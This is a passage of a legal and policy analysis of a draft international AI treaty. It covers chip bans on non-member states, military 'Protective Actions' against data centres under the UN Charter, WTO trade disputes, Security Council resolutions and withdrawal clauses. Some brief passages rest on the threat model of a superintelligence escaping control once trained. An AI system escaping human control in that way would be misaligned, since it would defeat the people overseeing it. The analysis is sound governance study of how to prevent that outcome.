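Selling chips to C would require changing the MIRI draft, which normally bars chip sales to all non-members. Scher and colleagues count the right to own and make chips as a reason to join, and selling to C would weaken that incentive. Members could preserve much of it by routinely approving sales to one another while requiring a separate licence for each sale to C. C would also have no vote on the rules. Small countries might still choose the licence over membership, but most of them would be buying chips for ordinary services, and members would know where those chips were.

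Offering access to chips gives members less influence over how C uses the hardware it already has. The 2,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in six days without C buying more. But chips last only a few years, and C would need members' permission to replace them. If C hoped to build a data centre business, one secret run for B would not be worth losing its suppliers. The offer might not persuade C if it shared B's aims or had another source of chips.

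## Non-members that refuse, and members that withdraw

C can turn down arbitration, keep inspectors out and tell A that the data centre is not A's concern. If C refuses everything, members can use only measures that do not need its consent, from refusing to sell it chips to bombing the data centre. B can escape a ruling on what it did by leaving the treaty first.

### Chip denial and Protective Actions

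The MIRI draft's presumption against sales to non-members covers AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues also want the treaty organisation to authorise and track sales of ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011, and chips made with it are common in cars and phones, so C's carmakers could have trouble buying parts unrelated to AI.

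C could still rent AI chips in members' data centres, where monitors would check how it used them, though the drafters suggest members could end this access too. In its post on non-members, MIRI adds import bans on C's AI services and restrictions on raw materials. It also wants researchers to risk arrest if they move to a non-member to continue forbidden work.

No member would have to enforce the treaty's limits against C. Members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others, according to MIRI's summary. A government that disliked a measure could decline to take part, but if it closed its airspace to A's aircraft, A could accuse it of impeding the measure.

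Aircraft could matter because Article XII allows military action. A member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must stop once the threat is gone, and it may not use the operation to annex territory or change the state's government.

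Article II of the draft presumes that any project exceeding the training limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, so A would not have to show that anyone in C wanted it. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a quarter of the computing that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model publicly available since January 2025. The building in C could therefore become a target even if the model trained there was no better than one that anyone can already download.

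Only members would review the attack. In the November version, the United States and China would have to agree that an action was unjustified, so either could block a finding against itself. Article XII of the September version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a little better because the 15-seat council would report to all the members.

Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. C has made no such promise, so it could regard the strike as an armed attack, shoot back and call on its allies. If C had nuclear weapons, as India does, few governments would want to act against it under Article XII.

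### Force against a state that never agreed

Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, and that a state that waited to be attacked would respond too late. They also think governments would act with or without permission, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

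Others also expect governments to act without a treaty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival nears superintelligence, and will strike its data centres with cyberattacks or missiles. If the forecast is right, Article XII would put limits on attacks that would happen even without a treaty.

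That argument does not make the strikes legal, though it is a reasonable argument for having rules. The Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". This prohibition protects C whether or not it joins the AI treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, A and B cannot give up that protection for C without its consent, and under Article 103 of the Charter, duties under the Charter override duties under any other treaty.

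States can give up some of their own protection against intervention. In 2000 the founders of the African Union gave it a right to intervene in member states to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers still argue about how far such advance consent reaches. An AI treaty could include similar consent from its members. That consent would cover a strike on a data centre in B but not one in C, which never gave it.

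Much therefore depends on whether a state may defend itself before an attack. Many governments say that it may if the attack is imminent, though others disagree. The traditional test comes from the dispute over a British raid on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be instant and leave no time to deliberate. A training run would hardly meet that test, since it takes days or weeks and produces a model that someone would still have to use in an attack.

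A newer test of imminence suits the drafters better. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed principles for defence against armed groups. They would let a government deciding whether an attack is imminent also consider how much harm it would do and whether there would be a later chance to stop it. Britain endorsed the principles in 2017. If a superintelligence could escape control as soon as it existed, the last chance to stop it might come during the training run.

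Even this test requires an expected attack. Carayannis and Draper, in an article on superintelligence and war, distinguish a system that a state uses to wage war from one that wages war on its own behalf. Self-defence fits the first danger fairly well but the second badly, because C would be risking an accident rather than planning an attack. MIRI worries mainly about the accident.

States can sometimes excuse an illegal act by showing that it was the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger, which lawyers call necessity. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn its oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. Necessity might cover seizing a shipment of chips at sea, but it does not cover aggression against another state.

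The Security Council has responded inconsistently to strikes on suspected weapons sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, with the United States voting in favour. It adopted no such resolution after the strikes on Iran in 2025. But the United States had taken part in those strikes and could have vetoed a resolution, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the strikes were lawful.

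Article XII could also endanger the rest of the treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with one of the few rules from which no state may depart, and the ban on aggression is generally considered one of them. Under Article 44, a court cannot strike out the conflicting clause and keep the rest. B could therefore argue that the treaty never bound it. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only the force that the Charter already permits. The drafters could write that limit into the article without taking any lawful power from A, because the treaty cannot authorize force that the Charter prohibits.

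A strike could also hurt people with no part in the dispute. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the United Arab Emirates suffered outages after attacks on Amazon's data centres there. The 2,000 chips in C may share a building with servers that hold hospital records or run a payments system, and A might not know it.

### Trade bans and the ozone treaty

Members are in a much stronger legal position if they simply stop selling to C. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. Visa bans are generally lawful too.

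The best-known trade restrictions on non-members are in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which controls ozone-destroying chemicals such as CFCs. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

Article 4 has an exemption that the MIRI draft lacks. Members may trade with a non-member despite the bans if a meeting of the members determines that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and it has submitted data to show this.

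In 2009 the treaty became the first UN treaty that every state had ratified. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made staying out worse than joining, and that members rarely had to use them because the threat was credible. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992.

The effect of the bans is hard to separate from everything else that helped. Chemical companies found substitutes at a tolerable cost. India and China held out until rich countries promised to pay for the change, and joined after the members created a fund in 1990. Under an AI treaty, states would have to give up something that has no substitute. C might be more willing to accept expensive refrigerators than to stay permanently behind the United States and China.

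The bans also worked because the protocol's members accounted for most of the market from the start. The protocol could enter into force only when it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could have a similar rule and enter into force only when the states that make most of the world's advanced chips and chipmaking machines have joined. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stayed out, a ban on selling chips to C would mostly help their companies.

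Under Article 4, the members considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned. AI services raise a similar problem, because a customer using a chatbot from C cannot tell how much computing went into its training. MIRI's import ban on AI services would be easier to enforce if it covered every service from C, but it would then punish companies that had not trained any models.

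The exemption would answer some of that complaint. If C reported its large clusters, let inspectors check them and kept its training runs below the limit, members would treat its companies like their own. Drafters should let the technical staff decide whether C qualifies, using published criteria. If the decision needed the consent of the United States and China, either could keep a competitor on the banned list.

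### A complaint at the World Trade Organization

C has promised nothing under the AI treaty, but it may well belong to the WTO, whose members have promised not to discriminate among one another or to restrict exports. A ban on selling chips to C would break both promises unless an exception applied. C could request consultations and, if they failed, ask for a panel after 60 days. No government challenged the ozone bans in this way, so nobody knows how a panel would treat a trade ban imposed under another treaty.

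Members could rely on the exception for measures necessary to protect human life, provided that they did not discriminate unfairly. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied a ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries. The United States then offered talks to the rest and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 it won against Malaysia. A chip ban would stand a better chance if members had first offered C talks and an exemption if it complied.

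*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle can also justify restrictions on AI that another state challenges. Under this principle, states should act against severe risks even without conclusive proof. But when Europe invoked it to defend a ban on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 1998 that the principle did not override the requirement in WTO law for a scientific risk assessment.

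Most governments would rather plead national security. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. Two of these could apply to AI chips: trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed, though they give governments a good deal of discretion.

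| Case | Measure | What the panel decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia, 2019 | Russian limits on goods crossing its territory | Emergency existed after 2014; Russia won |
| Qatar v. Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | Emergency existed, but the failure had no plausible link to security |
| China and others v. United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | No emergency |
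| Hong Kong v. United States, 2022 | Labelling Hong Kong's goods as made in China | Tensions not grave enough to be an emergency |

On this reading, A could not call its relations with C an emergency merely because C had stayed out of the AI treaty. A would need a real crisis, such as evidence that C was conducting a large secret training run and refused to stop it. The military exception may be more useful to A, since businesses and armies can use the same chips. But applying it to the 28-nanometre parts in C's cars would be hard to justify.

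The United States, the most powerful member, would run the smallest legal risk, because if it lost it could appeal to the empty Appellate Body and leave the dispute unresolved. If C were Malaysia, it could use the interim appeal arrangement to obtain a final ruling against the EU over the Netherlands' refusal to sell ASML machines, but not one against the United States over NVIDIA's chips.

Treaty members could avoid the dispute by asking the WTO for a waiver in advance. In 2003 the WTO waived its rules for members that had asked to take part in the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another so that rebel groups cannot sell them to fund wars. A waiver formally needs the approval of three quarters of the WTO's members, but they usually decide by consensus, so C might be able to block it. Offering C an exemption if it complies would make its objection less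 persuasive.

### What the Security Council could order

The UN Security Council can bind C to a measure that C hasn't agreed to, because C accepted the council's authority when it joined the UN. Once the council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it can order C to stop a training run, order every state to stop supplying C with chips, or authorise force. Each of these decisions needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto.

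A resolution could also help with the legal problems above. The WTO agreement exempts actions that a state takes under the Charter to maintain peace and security, so C would have little chance of overturning a chip ban ordered by the council. If the council authorised a strike, the states carrying it out would not have to justify it by an overly broad reading of self-defence.

The council has imposed general rules on states outside a treaty before. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It applies to India, Israel and Pakistan, although none of them has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution could require every state to register large clusters and forbid private companies to train above the limit. C would then have to enforce the limit against the company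 from B, even though C had not joined the AI treaty.

Some governments would object that the 15 members of the Security Council should not legislate for the world, as several did over Resolution 1540. They would have more reason to object to a resolution on AI, since the United States and China could use the council to preserve their own lead. The resolution would be easier to defend if it set the same limits for its sponsors.

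The veto is less of an obstacle to action against an outsider than to action against a permanent member. If the United States and China had founded the treaty, both would have reasons to restrain C, and they would need only to keep Russia, Britain and France from vetoing the resolution. But if B were the United States or China and had ordered the run in C, it could veto the resolution. C might also find a protector after a resolution had passed. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for the panel years earlier. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, but it closed at the end of April.

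No resolution of this kind is likely soon. Gopal and Manjunath report in *Can India bell the AI cat?* that Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. They add that Britain has offered to act as an honest broker between Washington and Beijing and plans to seek common principles during its G20 presidency next year. Such principles would be useful but would not bind C.

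### Whether C's absence stops a case against B

A may sue B instead of C. B would then probably argue that the tribunal cannot proceed without C, citing the *Monetary Gold* case. In that case, Italy wanted looted gold as compensation for a bank that Albania had nationalised. Albania's responsibility was therefore the very subject of the decision, and the court would not judge it without Albania's consent.

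The rule does not bar every case that has implications for an absent state. Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, Britain and New Zealand had governed together, sued Australia alone for failing to restore land ruined by phosphate mining. Australia objected that a ruling against it would imply that the other two were also responsible. In 1992 the court accepted that the ruling might have such implications but held that the case could go ahead, because it did not have to decide whether the other two were responsible before deciding whether Australia was.

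Portugal sued Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. To decide whether Australia had acted lawfully in making the treaty, the International Court of Justice would first have had to decide whether Indonesia could lawfully make it for East Timor. Indonesia had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so in 1995 the court declined to decide the case.

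In A's case, then, the location of the data centre does not matter much. What matters is whether the tribunal must rule on C's legal position before it can rule on B's. The answer depends on how A frames its claim:

| Claim | What the tribunal would have to decide about C | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| B failed to stop its company from training above the limit | Only what happened in the building | The case goes ahead |
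| B helped C train a model, contrary to B's own promise not to assist | Only that C did the training | The case goes ahead |
| B was an accomplice to C's breach of international law | Whether C broke the law | The tribunal declines |
| B must surrender chips that C's government claims to own | Who owns the chips | The tribunal declines to order it |

A should therefore accuse B of breaking B's own promises and say as little as possible about C's. The treaty can make this easier by forbidding members to help anyone exceed the limit. The MIRI draft forbids helping with prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or supplying chips for it. Drafters should extend this ban to training runs. Otherwise, a claim that B had helped C might fail, because C would have broken no promise that B could have helped it break.

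The rule could also protect A. Suppose A sabotages the building and B sues, claiming the attack abused Article XII. A tribunal could decide whether A had issued the public statement the article requires, or whether the damage was excessive. But if A pleads self-defence, the tribunal might have to decide whether C was about to attack A, and it could not do that in C's absence. C would have to bring its own case, if it could find a court with jurisdiction over A.

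B could also raise the objection just to gain time. Nauru waited three years for a ruling that its case could proceed. An AI tribunal could hear the objection together with the main arguments instead of in a separate round, and keep interim measures in force meanwhile. A's engineers would still have no access to the building, so a tribunal that can rule on B may lack the evidence to do so.

### Leaving the treaty

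A member whose case is going badly can give notice that it is leaving the treaty. Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the member decides for itself whether this has happened.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed how little a notice period can achieve. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, when inspectors were asking about its plutonium, and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was ending the suspension and would be out of the treaty the next day. It went on to build nuclear weapons. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate and that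 the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

A treaty can easily fix the one-day problem by requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the notice period. It is much harder to stop a state from leaving with what it acquired as a member. B could join, buy chips from other members on favourable terms, then withdraw and use the chips for whatever it liked.

The MIRI draft's withdrawal terms are meant to stop a member from building dangerous AI after it leaves. The member must give 12 months' notice and spend that year helping the others make sure it can't. It must move its chipmaking machines and every cluster above the 16-chip threshold to a place abroad that the executive council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions, like any other non-member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little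 precedent for these terms.

The terms might work for a small state as a condition of buying the chips. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept them, because either country would have to dismantle its entire AI industry to leave a treaty it believed was endangering it. The November version also has no provision removing a departing superpower from the council during the notice period, so it would apparently keep its seat. It could then veto every proposed destination for its chips, refuse to destroy them, and wait for the year to end.

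B would still have broken the treaty by keeping the chips. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not cancel obligations a state incurred while it was a member, unless the treaty says otherwise. But the remaining members would have to enforce those obligations with the same chip bans and threats they could use against C.

The drafters also mention measures that would need less cooperation from a departing state. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, or members could require chips to obtain regular approval from several governments to keep running. If B left, the others would stop approving its chips. This is better than demanding that B hand them over, but it depends on tamper-resistant hardware that does not exist yet. Members could also place their clusters in third countries that could confiscate them, which would make a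 country like C one of the treaty's most important members.

Finke proposes only four months' notice so that a member could withdraw in time to stay ahead if a non-member obtained enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and began to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months. MIRI's 12-month notice period is meant instead to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves.

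| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | None |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer during an armed conflict | None |
| MIRI draft | 12 months, with removal of chips | None |

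A four-month notice period would be shorter than those in most of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It could also encourage the race he fears. If one member gave notice whenever an outsider began to build, the others might follow, and the treaty could end in less time than it takes to finish a large data centre. Letting members raise the training limit together in an emergency, while inspections continued, would address his scenario better.

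Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Without the clause, a member could leave under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention only if all the others agreed, the members had intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implied it. Article 62 also permits withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider's progress in AI might count. But Article 62 covers only changes that the members did not foresee, and members that had written detailed rules about non-members could hardly claim that they had not foreseen such progress.

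### Cases that outlast membership

Withdrawal does not end a case that another state has already filed. In December 1951 Liechtenstein sued Guatemala over its treatment of Friedrich Nottebohm, a German-born businessman who had become a citizen of Liechtenstein. Guatemala's acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction expired the following month. The court held in 1953 that it could still hear the case, because the acceptance had been in force when Liechtenstein filed.

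Colombia tested the rule more recently. In November 2012, days after losing a judgment about its sea border with Nicaragua, it gave a year's notice that it was leaving the treaty that let Latin American states sue each other at the court. Nicaragua filed a new case on 26 November 2013, one day before the withdrawal took effect. Colombia argued that its notice had already blocked new cases. The court rejected this argument in 2016, and in 2022 it found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights at sea.

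The notice period also stops a state from avoiding a lawsuit by withdrawing just before it is filed. On 6 April 1984 the United States told the court that its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American countries, effective immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later. The court held that the United States could not use the exclusion against Nicaragua, because the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance.

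If the AI treaty gave members the right to sue, member A could file a case against member B at any time before B's withdrawal took effect. The tribunal could form after B had left, keep the interim measures in place and decide whether B had complied while it was a member. It could not judge a training run that B began after leaving. The MIRI draft has no tribunal, and it has no provision for a complaint that is still before its council when the accused state leaves.

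A might not find out in time. A secret run could come to light years later, when a former employee of B's company talked or the model appeared somewhere. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that ceases to be a member remains answerable for what it did before then. Russia ceased to be a member in September 2022, and the court in Strasbourg still accepts complaints about its earlier conduct. An AI treaty could likewise let members sue a former member over its conduct during membership for, say, five years after it leaves.

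Under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, a member that is fighting a war when its notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the war is over. An AI treaty could similarly keep a member bound while a complaint against it was pending, so that B could not restart the cluster before the ruling. This extension would need a time limit of perhaps a year, or A could keep B in the treaty indefinitely by filing one complaint after another.
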